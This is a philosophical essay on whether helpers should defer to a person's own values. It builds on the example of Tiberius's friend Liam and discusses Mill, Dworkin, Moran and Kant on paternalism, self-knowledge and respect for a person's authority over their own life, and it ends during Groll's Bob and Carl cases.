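# The presumption of deference to a person's own values in helping them

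## What it means to defer to someone's values when helping them

To help someone is to try to make their life go better, so a helper needs some idea of what "better" means for that person. She can draw on her own view of a good life, a general theory of what is good for people, or what the person cares about. Many philosophers hold that she should start from what the person cares about and depart from it only for good reason. This is the presumption of deference. It bears on friendship, family life, medicine, therapy, and laws that protect people from themselves.

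In *Helping Friends*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius describes a friend she calls Liam, who she thinks is ruining his life. He is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man who seems to everyone else to be making him unhappy. Tiberius wants to help but is very unsure how. Liam could easily find an attempt condescending, or it could do no good. It also matters who makes the attempt. Liam's therapist knows his situation and can be blunt. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he will suspect her motives, and Tiberius thinks his mother will help most by saying nothing. Friends have to be careful, but they might find a way to talk with him about what the relationship is doing to the things he cares about.

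Tiberius's judgment that Liam is ruining his life raises a problem besides tact, because she has to apply some standard. If the standard is her own, Liam can fairly answer that he is not trying to live her life. If it is his, she has to find out what he cares about and allow that he may be wrong about how to get it, or even about what he cares about.

### Values, wants and choices

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius describes valuing as a coordinated pattern of emotion and motivation towards something that a person regards as relevant to how her life goes. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, minds missing a ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she thinks about how her life is going. Mere preferences are less stable and have less to do with how people plan. A review of Tiberius's later book, *Well-Being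 as Value Fulfillment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that valuing includes a judgement that the thing is good in some way. The book defends the value fulfilment theory, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils suitable values over time.

Tiberius leaves open what Liam values, so suppose that he cares most about a lasting marriage, his old friends and his work as a music teacher. On a given evening he may want above all to avoid a quarrel with his fiancé, but that want will pass. Saying yes to the proposal was a single choice, and it is weak evidence of what he values because people also say yes out of loneliness or fatigue. A friend who takes Liam's values as her guide is therefore not committed to going along with the want or the choice.

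The elements of valuing, such as judgment and emotion, can also conflict. If Liam judges that this marriage matters and yet dreads the wedding, the dread could mean that he does not value the marriage as much as he thinks, or that he does value it and will find it hard to live up to. According to the review of Tiberius's book, her theory is ambiguous on this point, and a friend trying to understand Liam would face the same ambiguity.

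People value some things as means to others and some as parts of others. In Tiberius's examples, a person might run marathons for the sake of health, or value music by playing the piano, where the playing is part of what they value. She also imagines Jane, who cares about creativity and accomplishment and relies on writing novels for both, though she has no talent for it. A friend can fully accept Jane's ends, think that writing novels is the wrong way to pursue them, and help her look for an art she would be better at. Similarly, if Liam cares about his old friends and his fiancé is driving them away, a friend can point this out without questioning any of Liam's values.

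This reasoning has a limit that Jane's case does not show. Liam may value this particular man for his own sake, since people do not usually love a fiancé as a means to companionship that a more suitable fiancé would provide. If so, a friend who calls the engagement a poor means to a happy marriage has redescribed Liam's values to suit her own conclusion. She would have to argue instead that this value conflicts with others that matter more to him. Tiberius argues this way about a woman who stays with an abusive partner, claiming that valuing the relationship conflicts with other things she values more, or should value more if she is to live a life rich in fulfilled values. The "should" goes beyond what the woman actually cares about.

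### What deference does not require

Deferring to someone's values means using their values, not the helper's, as the standard for what counts as helping. This is different from obedience, though people confuse the two. If Liam asks an old friend to stay away because his fiancé dislikes her, she can keep in touch and still be acting on his values, since he cares about his old friends. A caterer who follows Liam's instructions exactly obeys him without having any view about what is good for him.

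The helper also does not have to share the person's values. Tiberius discusses Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. She admits that her own beliefs would probably lead her to try to talk him into joining a different church, and then lists what she might have missed. Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man leads to damnation. He may not care that much about romance. If she suggests changing churches, he may lose one of the few people he can talk to about the problem. A friend who thinks Joe's theology is false can still accept that any help has to accommodate his faith.

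Flattery can be hard to tell from deference. A friend who praises Liam's fiancé pleases Liam for the moment. But if Liam cares about a lasting marriage, the truth about the man he is marrying is useful to him, and a friend who withholds it to stay in his favour is looking after herself.

### Presumption, burden of proof and defeaters

*On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) starts from a definition that goes back to the logician Richard Whately, on which a presumption is a supposition that stands until someone brings sufficient reason against it. Godden's *Presumptions in argument* (2011) explains the idea through the burden of proof. Someone who asserts a claim ordinarily has to support it, but when a claim is presumed, the burden falls on whoever would reject it. So Liam's friend can take his wish for a marriage seriously without first establishing that marriage is good for him, and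 anyone who proposes to set that value aside has to say why.

Godden also quotes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who held that a presumption entitles people to act as if a claim is true without entitling them to believe it. In Liam's case, his friend may privately doubt that Liam knows his own mind and still have to proceed, for now, as if he does.

It is not obvious that the person who interferes should bear the burden of justification. Gerald Dworkin observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that acting for someone's good against their wishes interferes with their liberty, so the person who interferes seems to owe a justification. But it also aims to benefit them, which suggests that the person who objects owes one instead. On Dworkin's reading, John Stuart Mill placed the burden on the objector when the person being helped is a child, and on the interferer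 when that person is an adult of sound mind.

A presumption of deference is less strict than a fixed rule. Mill's principle of liberty, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism"*, is a fixed rule. It holds that a person's own good is never a sufficient warrant for using power over him against his will. Dworkin argued in his 1972 paper *Paternalism* that Mill's utilitarian reasoning supports only a presumption against interference, which allows exceptions. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Reasoning Practically* (2000), says that a presumption has an "unless-and-until clause" attached. Her example is Anglo-American law, which treats a mother's husband as the father of her child unless there are indications to the contrary. An exception in one case leaves the presumption in place for other cases, but people can revise or discard the presumption itself if they come to think it a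 bad one.

At the other extreme, a helper could treat Liam's values as one reason among many, to weigh alongside his health, his finances and his friends' opinion of the fiancé. Neither side would carry a burden of proof, and the heavier side would win, however small the margin. This differs in practice from a presumption when the helper knows little or the reasons balance. Weighing then gives no answer, or one that depends on a guess, whereas under a presumption the helper goes by Liam's values.

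Ullmann-Margalit defends a presumption in favour of acting on more knowledge rather than less. She argues that following it gives better results in the long run than the opposite presumption or case-by-case balancing. Anyone who defends deference in the same way would have to show that it also does better than those alternatives, which depends largely on how well people judge for themselves and for one another.

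Philosophers call whatever removes or outweighs a presumption a defeater, and they commonly distinguish two kinds, following John Pollock. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. An undercutting defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, is a reason for doubting that the evidence bears on the conclusion in the usual way. For example, something that looks red is presumably red, but someone who learns that all the light in the room is red can no longer presume this, even though the object may still be red.

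In Liam's case the two look like this:

- **Undercutting:** Liam says that this marriage is what he cares about most, but he says so only when his fiancé is listening.
- **Rebutting:** Liam confides to his therapist that he has never cared about being married and is going through with it to placate his fiancé.

The undercutting evidence leaves Liam's friend not knowing what he values, so the sensible response is to talk to him alone. The rebutting evidence gives her a positive reason to think that the reported value is not his. (A rebutting defeater can also show that a value he really holds is bad for him.) Much of what friends say against a fiancé, such as that he runs up debts or is rude to waiters, is neither kind of evidence. It bears on whether the marriage will give Liam what he wants from it, and his friends can raise it with him on that basis.

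Godden and Douglas Walton proposed that any evidence against a presumed claim defeats the presumption. By that standard one awkward remark from Liam would be enough, so defenders of deference need a presumption that is harder to defeat. Godden and Walton leave room for one, because they also hold that how hard a presumption is to defeat depends on its grounds. They add that defeat removes only the claim's privileged standing, and any evidence that supported the claim keeps its weight. So a friend who shows that Liam's account of himself is unreliable has not shown that her values should replace his.

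Tiberius's own advice has this structure. A helper should usually not ignore a person's actual values, but doing so can make sense when the values are truly harmful, the person could change, the relationship is suitable, and the helper knows enough to judge all this. For the relationship, she mentions trust, intimacy, skill in communicating and how far the two lives intertwine. Only the condition about harm concerns the merits of the values. The rest concern the helper and her chances of success, so Liam's mother could be right about the fiancé and still do best to keep quiet.

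### Paternalism and the forms of help

Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which most later writers use or amend, has three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, when

- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- the other has not consented, and
- the only motive is the belief that it will improve the other's welfare or otherwise serve their interests, values or good.

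A friend who falsely tells Liam that the registry office has cancelled his booking, hoping that a delay will bring him to his senses, meets all three conditions. Dworkin prefers to define paternalism neutrally, without including wrongness in the definition, and then ask when it is justified. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, accepts the mainstream view that there is always some reason against paternalism, which other reasons may outweigh. Daniel Groll, whom van Oosterum criticises, thinks that a person's will can make their good irrelevant, whereas van Oosterum would weigh the two.

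A helper can defer to someone's values and still act paternalistically. Deference concerns the standard by which the helper measures the person's good, while paternalism concerns whether the person gets the final say. Dworkin's weak paternalist will make someone who really prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt, because going without it defeats that person's own end. He defers to the person's values but overrides their choice. A strong paternalist will also make a motorcyclist who truly prefers the wind in his hair wear a helmet, on the ground that the motorcyclist's ends are mistaken. A friend who openly urges Liam to value his independence more and marriage less is not deferring to his values, but she is not acting paternalistically either, since she leaves the decision to him.

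Advice therefore raises the issue in its mildest form. The 2014 revision of Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists information and good arguments among the things people normally contrast with paternalism. Advice can still be condescending, or based on the adviser's standard rather than Liam's, but he is free to ignore it.

A refusal to help is harder to classify. Van Oosterum discusses a friend who asks to borrow money that you are sure he will use to make himself worse off. Refusing may not meet Dworkin's interference condition, since the friend has no claim on the money. Dworkin sees no clear interference when a father who distrusts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. Yet van Oosterum reports that David Enoch, who uses the loan example, thinks refusing for the friend's own good can wrong him, because what he does with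 the money is his business. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which includes acts and omissions that limit someone's liberty or interfere with his decision-making while showing indifference to his values. Motive matters too. Someone who declines to pay for Liam's wedding because she cannot afford it, or will not put her name to it, is not being paternalistic, because she is not acting for his good.

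Covert help especially raises the question of deference when it relies on concealment or deceit. Dworkin takes his consent condition to cover people who do not know what is happening to them, since they neither agree nor refuse. His example is a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She clearly acts for his good and without his consent, though Dworkin is unsure whether she limits his liberty. He thinks lies are a clearer case of limiting liberty, because they make some options harder to take and hide that difficulty from the person. Secret help that only adds an option, such as an anonymous gift towards Liam's rent, interferes very little. But a secret helper gives up the easiest check on her judgement, because the person she helps cannot tell her that she has misread what he cares about. Tiberius ranks ways of overriding someone's values from advice, through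 withdrawing support, to coercion and force, and holds that her conditions for overriding them become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive.

Defenders of the presumption give three main arguments for it. The argument from self-knowledge is that people usually know better than anyone else what they care about. The argument from respect is that a person's life is theirs to direct, whether or not they direct it well. The argument from the fallibility of outside judges is that helpers who set people's values aside go wrong so often that restraint works better as a general practice. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, reports two liberal objections to paternalism that are similar to the last two arguments, one based on a right of autonomy and the other on the claim that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. Evidence against one argument need not defeat the others.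 Proof that Liam deceives himself about what he wants would damage the argument from self-knowledge but leave the argument from respect largely intact. A therapist's long record of being right about such engagements would weaken only the argument from fallibility.

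## The argument that people know best what they care about

One reason Mill gives in *On Liberty* for letting adults run their own lives is that even an ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about his or her own feelings and circumstances. He argues separately that outsiders who interfere tend to do it badly.

Mill writes of *means* of knowledge, and a person can have the means without using them. Liam could probably find out in one honest evening whether he dreads living with his fiancé, and he may have avoided that evening for a year. Mill's claim therefore allows for people who are well placed to know their own minds and get them wrong. Adapted from liberty to helping, his argument runs as follows:

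1. An ordinary adult has far better means than anyone else of knowing his own feelings and circumstances.
2. What a person cares about shows mainly in his feelings and circumstances.
3. So an ordinary adult is far better placed than a helper to know what he cares about.
4. When someone is far better placed than you to know something, you should accept his account of it until you have sufficient reason not to.
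5. So a helper who means to act on a person's values should accept his account of them until she has sufficient reason not to.

Only premise 1 comes from Mill. The conclusion applies to a helper who already intends to act on the person's values, and it gives nobody a reason to adopt that aim. An uncle who thinks Liam's values are worthless could accept the whole argument and treat Liam as before.

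The doubtful step is premise 2. Tiberius describes valuing as a pattern of emotion, motivation and planning that lasts for years, and other people can observe much of that pattern. A friend who has watched Liam turn down better-paid work to keep teaching music has good evidence that he values teaching. On a day when his pupils have behaved badly, her evidence may be better than his. Premise 4 also depends on how much better Liam knows his values than his friend does. If he knows them only slightly better, she should combine their two accounts and give his slightly more weight. A presumption in his favour requires a difference closer to Mill's "immeasurably".

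### Better access

Philosophers call the special standing people have when they speak about their own minds "first-person authority." The simplest explanation is that hopes and fears are facts like any others, and each person has better access to their own than anyone else does.

Doyle's *There's Something About Authority* (2021) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. *Epistemic privilege* means that my beliefs about my own mind are more likely to be knowledge than my beliefs about yours. *Peculiar method* means that I reach those beliefs in a way open only to me. *Authority* means that what I say about my own mind has a standing that my remarks about your mind lack. None of these claims entails another. Introspection could be open only to me and still be unreliable, which would be a peculiar method without privilege. There could also be privilege without a peculiar method.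 Gilbert Ryle and Peter Carruthers held that people learn about their own minds by the same mechanisms they use on other people, and one can accept this while adding that the mechanisms work better on one's own mind.

Mill's argument requires that people know their own values better than others do, but not that they have a method of knowing them that others lack. Liam has been present at all of his own conversations, so he has more evidence about what he cares about than others do. This makes the argument fairly robust, since it holds even if nobody can look directly into their own mind. But an attentive friend or a good therapist can narrow an advantage that comes from having more evidence.

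Some of the evidence, though, is available only to the person herself. *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority* (Barz 2023) quotes Krista Lawlor's example of Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she finds herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn. When she learns that an acquaintance is pregnant, she notices what could be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" and may feel settled. A friend would have seen little of this. Still, Katherine has to interpret the evidence and can get it wrong, because the envy might be about the acquaintance's marriage or youth.

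The access account is therefore only as strong as people's self-knowledge is accurate, and each kind of error found in experiments reduces a person's advantage over an observant friend. Victoria McGeer identifies another weakness in *The moral development of first-person authority* (2007), where she argues that the traditional epistemological approach cannot explain why first-person authority matters to people's ability to function as rational agents. In *Expressing First-Person Authority*, Parrott points out that people defer to self-reports differently than to experts, and concludes that this deference rests on the speaker's agency rather than on superior knowledge.

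### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran developed the best-known account of this kind in *Authority and Estrangement*. His summary of the book, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. "What is it that I feel about him?" is a theoretical question, which a person answers by discovering a state that was already there. "What am I going to do now?" is a deliberative question, which a person answers by making a decision or commitment.

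Moran's main example is belief. When asked whether I believe it will rain, I normally think about the weather, not about myself. Philosophers call this *transparency*, meaning that I answer the question about my mind by answering a question about the world. Moran calls an answer reached this way an *avowal*. Because I form the belief by weighing the reasons for it, I can say what I believe without examining any evidence about myself. I also take responsibility for the belief, which no observer can do for me.

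People seem able to work out what they value in two ways. If a friend asks Liam whether marriage matters to him, he can recall how often he has talked about it and how he felt at other people's weddings. Or he can think about marriage itself, what forty years with one person would give him and what he would have to give up, and come to a view. His friend could review his past nearly as well as he can. She could also think about marriage and decide that it is worth having, but this would settle whether she values it, not whether Liam does.

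Moran's account can accommodate errors that weaken the access account. Suppose Liam misremembers how lonely he was in his twenties, mistakes anxiety for excitement, and gives the wrong reason for having said yes to the proposal. Each is a mistake about a state that existed before he considered it. If his authority came from reading such states well, a friend who read them better would have the better claim to say what he values. On Moran's account, his authority comes from his ability to settle what he values, which these mistakes leave intact. They can still lead him to a bad conclusion, since he is deliberating from a false premise about his loneliness. A friend can improve his deliberation by correcting the premise, but Liam still has to decide what he values.

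Other failures do count against Moran's account. He treats transparency as a standard that people can fall short of, and accepts that they sometimes can or must discover their attitudes in the theoretical way. Liam may conclude that his mother's approval means nothing to him and go on planning the wedding to win it. His conclusion then doesn't settle whether he values her approval, and he will have to find out roughly as his friends do. Barz discusses a similar case from the philosopher Brie Gertler. Nick grew up believing that spilt salt brings bad luck, but now regards this as superstition. If he asks himself whether the belief is reasonable, he will conclude that he does not hold it. But when he pictures the salt falling, he feels foreboding and realises that he still believes it. Values that people absorb in childhood could easily persist in the same way.

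A person can also exploit the difference between the two sorts of question. Moran interprets Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of bad faith as switching between the two stances to escape the demands of either. When a friend asks Liam to decide what he wants, he might say that he has always been the marrying kind, and when she mentions the quarrels, he might say that he has made his decision.

The most serious difficulty concerns desire. In *Knowing One's Own Desires*, Webber (2016) considers two things a person might deliberate about to settle what he wants. The first is whether the thing is good. But people often want what they judge they should not have. Someone can decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself gives the example of a person who is drawn to an activity precisely because it is disgusting, and who still acknowledges the desire as his own. Moran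 concedes that his treatment of belief applies to such cases only with "substantial modifications". The second is whether the thing is attractive to the person. This fits desire better, but to judge how attractive a new job is, someone has to know how much he already wants what it offers. Webber concludes that Moran's model works for desire only if people have another way of knowing their desires. He finds one in Sartre's idea that desires affect how the world appears, so that a person can notice them by attending to how things seem to him.

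The same difficulty is at least as pressing for values. Many people see that there is good reason to care about chess but do not care about it. Similarly, Liam's conclusion that marriage is a fine thing does not show that he cares about it. Valuing involves emotion and motivation as well as judgment, and Moran's account mainly supports Liam's authority about his judgment. To know the rest, he has to notice what he feels and wants, and there he can make the same errors that threaten the access account.

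### When a helper may stop believing someone

Doyle tries to say exactly what first-person authority is, without choosing between these explanations of it. He starts from Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept what anyone tells him unless he has stronger reasons not to. If Burge is right, remarks about trains and weather are presumed true just as remarks about oneself are. Doyle thinks the presumption in favour of self-reports is special because it is harder to defeat.

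His formulation covers a person who says that she is in some current, conscious state of mind. Hearers should presume that she is speaking the truth. They should reject her word only if they have evidence that it is false and evidence for a specific explanation of how she went wrong.

Suppose someone tells you that your mutual friend Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost. If you know that Tom is not a baseball fan, that is reason enough to disbelieve the report, even if you have no idea why the speaker got it wrong. Now suppose instead that a friend who does not drink coffee tells you that he wants a cup. His habits are some evidence that he doesn't. Doyle thinks you should believe him anyway, unless you have grounds for thinking that he is trying to fit in, drunk, or deceiving himself. You do not have to voice this explanation, and it may turn out to be false, provided that your evidence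 supports it.

Barz objects that the requirement is too strong on one reading and too weak on another. He uses a version of Ralph, a professor who says he believes men and women are equally intelligent but consistently treats women as less intelligent. Suppose the evidence against Ralph's statement is overwhelming but fits two explanations equally well. He may be lying to keep his colleagues' good opinion, or he may be protecting his self-image. Neither explanation has enough support, so on Doyle's formulation everyone must take Ralph at his word, which Barz finds absurd. If hearers need only evidence that *some* explanation exists, however, the requirement adds nothing. Everything that happens has some explanation, so evidence that Ralph's statement is false is already evidence that an explanation exists. The special presumption is then no stronger than the ordinary one.

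In another of Barz's cases, a hearer who likes conspiracy videos notices a friend blink oddly and infers that aliens have tampered with his brain. This case is less damaging because Doyle can reply, as Barz allows, that the blink does not really support the inference.

Doyle anticipates the problem about Ralph and suggests that whenever it seems acceptable to reject someone's self-report, there will be evidence for a specific explanation of why the person is wrong. But Barz built his case to lack such evidence, and it still seems acceptable to disbelieve Ralph. The demand for an explanation therefore fails as a strict condition, though it remains sensible advice. If a friend can think of no reason why Liam would be wrong about wanting coffee, or about wanting to marry, that gives her a reason to doubt her evidence that he is wrong. This reason weakens as she gathers more of that evidence.

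Doyle's formulation also has a problem in the opposite direction, which matters more to a helper. It asks for both rebutting evidence and something close to undercutting evidence. Suppose again that Liam calls the marriage the most important thing in his life only when his fiancé is listening. His friend can explain why he might say this falsely, but she has no evidence that it is false. Under Doyle's formulation, she should go on believing him. Yet Doyle remarks in a note that people refuse to take a drunk man's word even when they have no evidence about the subject he is discussing. Strong undercutting evidence ought to be enough for Liam's friend to suspend belief, even if it is not enough for her to believe the opposite.

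Barz also disputes Benjamin Winokur's more modest idea that a hearer has somewhat more reason to believe a person's report about herself than someone else's report about her. In one case Susan tells Herold that she has a toothache, and in the other Peggy tells him that Susan has one. Barz argues that the same further evidence (groaning, tooth decay, a brain scan) would bring Herold to full justification in both cases, so he must have started from the same level. This argument is weak because the further evidence would nearly settle the matter without either report, so it shows little about how much reason each report gave him. Peggy normally knows about the toothache because Susan told her or because she saw Susan wince, and Liam's sister is in the same position when she reports what he cares about.

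Doyle's formulation also covers less than a helper might hope, because it concerns only current conscious states. It clearly covers "I'm dreading Saturday." But "Marriage is what I care about most" is partly a report of a present judgment and partly a claim about a pattern over years, which Liam's friends have also observed.

### Disabled people's reports about their own lives

The presumption in favour of self-reports is hardest to maintain when hearers think they already know the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) records that until recently people widely regarded disability as a tragedy, or at least as a misfortune that significantly detracts from well-being. Someone who says her life with a disability is going well contradicts this assumption, and Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, discuss how regularly hearers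 fail to take such testimony seriously.

Hilary Yancey defends disabled people's testimony about their own well-being in *Disability and First-Person Testimony* (2018). She relies on the principle that you should trust what people tell you whenever you recognise that they are in a position to know it. People are ordinarily in the best position to know the subjective side of their own well-being, so anyone who wants to disregard their reports must point to a defeater, meaning a reason not to trust them.

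Yancey examines the usual reasons for doubting disabled people's favorable testimony about disability. Other disabled people give the opposite testimony, and a cheerful report might seem to ignore the harms and difficulties that disabilities bring. The speaker may also have adapted her preferences irrationally to her situation, or come to expect little from life. Yancey argues that none of these reasons defeats the testimony in every case, so at least some of it stands as evidence, alongside other evidence about disability.

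Conflicting testimony looks like the weakest of the proposed defeaters. If one deaf woman says deafness has been a small loss for her and another says it has been a great one, both can be right, because each is talking about her own life. Evidence of hardship is not much stronger, since the speaker usually knows the hardships better than her hearers do. Low expectations are a more serious worry, because they could lead someone to sincerely misjudge her own life. But a doubter needs some evidence that this speaker's expectations are low, and her disability is not evidence of that.

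In a largely sympathetic comment on Yancey's paper, a philosopher raises three questions and tries to answer them on Yancey's behalf: where the worry about such testimony comes from and why she chose these defeaters, how common the testimony is and why that matters, and on what grounds anyone should distrust it in a particular case. The last question matters most to a helper, who is dealing with one person. Showing that no defeater works in every case doesn't answer that question, because low expectations may still undermine one woman's report and not another's.

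Yancey's principle supports trusting people only about what they are in a position to know. A deaf woman is the best source on whether she values her life as a deaf person. If she says that deafness makes nobody worse off, she is making a claim about many other people's lives, and her own experience is one piece of evidence among others.

### What a person cares about, what is good for him and what will work

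The whole argument from self-knowledge has the same limit, because knowing what one cares about is different from knowing what is good for one. Tiberius observes that a life sometimes goes badly because the person wants the wrong things, or gets satisfaction from them. On her theory, helpers should attend to what people value now, and also to how they could develop values that are more achievable and sustainable, suit their emotions better and hold up when they reflect on them. Liam's self-knowledge is a reason to trust him about his current values, but a divorced friend might know more than he does about whether he would be better off caring less about marriage.

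The argument also does not show that people know best how to get what they care about. Mill claimed that people know their own feelings and circumstances better than others do. This is often true of circumstances like a person's income or health, but much less often true of the people he lives with. Liam can be certain that he wants a lasting marriage but wrong about whether his fiancé will stay. A friend who has seen the fiancé leave two earlier partners has evidence that Liam could not get by introspection. Similarly, Tiberius's would-be novelist Jane knows that she cares about creativity, but her readers can judge her talent better than she can.

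Even where Liam knows best, his knowledge helps his friend only if he shares it. A review of Tiberius's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that any theory of well-being leaves a helper with the "informational challenge" of learning enough about her friend and what would make his life go well. She will mostly have to ask him, and she should ask in private. If he says "I suppose I must love him, I've stayed this long", he is inferring his feelings from his behaviour, and she has watched the same behaviour and can fairly offer a different interpretation. If he has thought about the marriage and tells her that it is what he wants, she can question his reasons and tell him what she knows about the fiancé. Mill thought people could press such considerations on someone even when he would rather not hear them. But she should not tell Liam that he doesn't really want to get married unless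 she has strong evidence and, if possible, some idea of how he came to be mistaken.

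## The argument from respect for a person's authority over their own life

A person may be a poor judge of his own feelings and still be entitled to decide whom he marries. People ordinarily accept this. An accountant can tell a client that a purchase is foolish, but the client decides because the money is his, even if the accountant understands money better. The argument from respect applies the same reasoning to a person's whole life.

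### Kant on other people's happiness

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that everyone has a duty to pursue two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. He thinks nobody can have a duty to make himself happy, because everyone already wants to be happy and a duty is a constraint on people who would rather do otherwise. Nor can anyone have a duty to perfect somebody else, because a person's perfection lies in setting his own ends by his own idea of duty, and no one else can do that for him. Kant also remarks that other people can force me to act for the sake of their ends but cannot force me to make those ends mine. For example, a mother might bully her son into cancelling his wedding, but she could not bully him into adopting her plans for his life as his own.

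Kant understands happiness as a lasting satisfaction with one's condition, and he leaves others to decide what counts as part of theirs. In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy quote a passage where he writes that he can benefit someone only in accordance with that person's concepts of happiness, and not by forcing a gift on him, though he makes an exception for young children and the insane. They conclude that beneficence does not mean improving people by promoting ends they ought to have but don't. They also argue that the duty extends beyond rescue to projects nobody strictly needs, because Kant takes happiness to depend on each person's own choice of career, attachments and pastimes. A friend who finds weddings absurd would still have some reason to help Liam rehearse the music for his.

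Kant limits the duty to ends that are not immoral. He also includes a negative duty not to tempt someone into something he will later feel guilty about. If Liam asks a friend to help him deceive his mother about the date, and the friend knows he will be ashamed of it afterwards, the friend should not make the deception easier. The duty is wide, meaning that Kant does not fix exactly how, or how much, a person must help. He adds that I may refuse people many things that they think will make them happy but I do not, unless they have a right to demand them from me.

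Kant speaks of the "bitter merit" of promoting other people's true welfare when they do not recognise it as such. This remark gives Liam's mother little support, though it could encourage her if taken alone, because Kant explicitly rules out forced gifts. He also attaches it to people who are unthankful and ungrateful, so he may have in mind someone who won't acknowledge a benefit, rather than someone whose idea of happiness the helper has set aside.

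### Overriding someone and declining to help

Kant treats declining to help people quite differently from overriding them. Suppose Liam wants to buy a flat with his fiancé and asks a friend to guarantee the mortgage. She expects the purchase to make him miserable. On Kant's view she may refuse, since Liam has no claim on her guarantee. She may not hide the bank's letters, because that would let her idea of happiness decide what happens in his life. And if she owes him the money for the deposit, she may not withhold it until he changes his mind, because the money is his.

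This difference matters even though Liam may lose the flat either way, because after a refusal he still has everything he had before he asked, including other people to ask. And if the friend had to put her name and savings behind whatever Liam counted as happiness, his ends would govern her life as well as his own. Kant's duty lets her choose which of Liam's ends to promote, and Baron and Fahmy think that she may choose the ones she believes will make him happy, although Kant does not say that she must.

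Refusing to help someone can still be a way of controlling him. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) argues that withholding information can be paternalistic. The other person then deliberates just as he would have anyway, which is what the paternalist is counting on. Cholbi thinks that offers can be paternalistic too, as when someone who thinks a man's judgement is worse than hers bribes him to do what is good for him, since the bribe has no connection with any reasons he already had. What matters on this view is whether the helper is trying to regulate the other person's choices because she trusts her own judgement more than his.

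That narrows Kant's permission but does not remove it. Liam's friend may decline to contribute to something she does not regard as a benefit. It is different if she refuses in order to make the purchase fall through, because she is then using her guarantee to pressure him. She could say the same thing in both cases, and may not be sure which she is doing. One way to find out is to imagine that Liam's sister offers to guarantee the mortgage instead. If his friend would try to talk the sister out of it rather than let it go ahead, then the friend was trying to decide for Liam, not just declining to contribute.

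### Sovereignty and substitution

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called a person's authority over their own life personal sovereignty. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, summarises his view as a right against interference in matters within a person's private realm, which includes only choices that do not directly violate the interests of others. Much of the idea's appeal comes from the comparison with states. A country does not have to show that it governs itself well before its neighbours are obliged to stay out, and a neighbour that could govern it better does not thereby gain a right to do so.

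Sovereignty in this sense is not a policy that people adopt because it pays. Mill and others thought that the practice of letting people decide for themselves rests in the end on the good it does, and Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, lists Feinberg among the critics of that idea. If the critics are right, evidence that a person governs himself badly does not by itself reduce his authority. (Feinberg did accept interference to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily, which philosophers call soft paternalism.)

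It is hard to say where the private realm ends. Liam's marriage will affect his mother, his old friends and perhaps his pupils, so in a loose sense it is not his business alone. Sheintul concedes the difficulty and suggests starting from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which would bring in matters such as health, the body, education, play, intimate relationships, religion, a person's conception of the good and personal possessions. Choosing a husband clearly falls within that list, but spending the sister's savings on the reception does not.

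In a passage that Groll quotes, Seana Shiffrin holds that behaviour may be paternalist even without concern for the other person's good, if the motive is simply that one person "knows better" than another about something the other has authority to do herself, or could do it better. Suppose Liam's sister rewrites his guest list without asking, because he is hopeless with lists and she can't bear to see it done badly. She is not a paternalist on Gerald Dworkin's definition, which requires a concern for the person's good, but she may well be on Shiffrin's. Liam is as annoyed as he would have been if she had done it for his sake. Cholbi quotes Shiffrin's description of such conduct as an intrusion and an insult, and argues that it insults people because it intrudes on their agency.

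Shiffrin's account also explains why some interference with a person's plans is innocent. She was writing about judges who refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Such a judge may simply be unwilling to help one party exploit the other. Critics call the refusal paternalistic, but this motive implies nothing about how well the weaker party chooses.

Both accounts assume that some matters are a person's own to decide. Shiffrin explains what it is to substitute one's own judgement for another person's, but not why others shouldn't do this with Liam's choice of husband. To answer that question, it helps to know first exactly what a helper owes to someone with this sort of authority.

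### Bob and Carl

Groll considers two patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs a surgically inserted feeding tube to get enough nutrition to survive. He understands his doctor's explanation that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he does not think the operation is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor ought not to operate, though she may try to change Bob's mind.

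Carl needs the same tube. He is somewhat confused about where he is and why, does not adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. He has never been competent to make decisions of this kind, so he has left no earlier instructions. He does understand that the tube requires surgery, and he insists that he does not want surgery. A surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose she decides against the tube because Carl's strong opposition matters more to her than all other considerations combined.

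Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate could both say, "He really needs the tube, but he won't get one because he insists that he doesn't want it." Groll thinks their reasons differ in an important way. Bob's refusal is in effect an order, which only he has the authority to give. It is supposed to end the doctor's deliberation rather than be weighed against the benefits of surgery. She cannot reject it on the grounds that complying would be bad for Bob, or decide how much it counts by asking how much good complying would do him. Groll calls a will with this standing *structurally decisive*. Carl cannot give such an order. His refusal matters because it bears on what is good for him, and if it settles that question, Groll calls his will *substantially decisive*.

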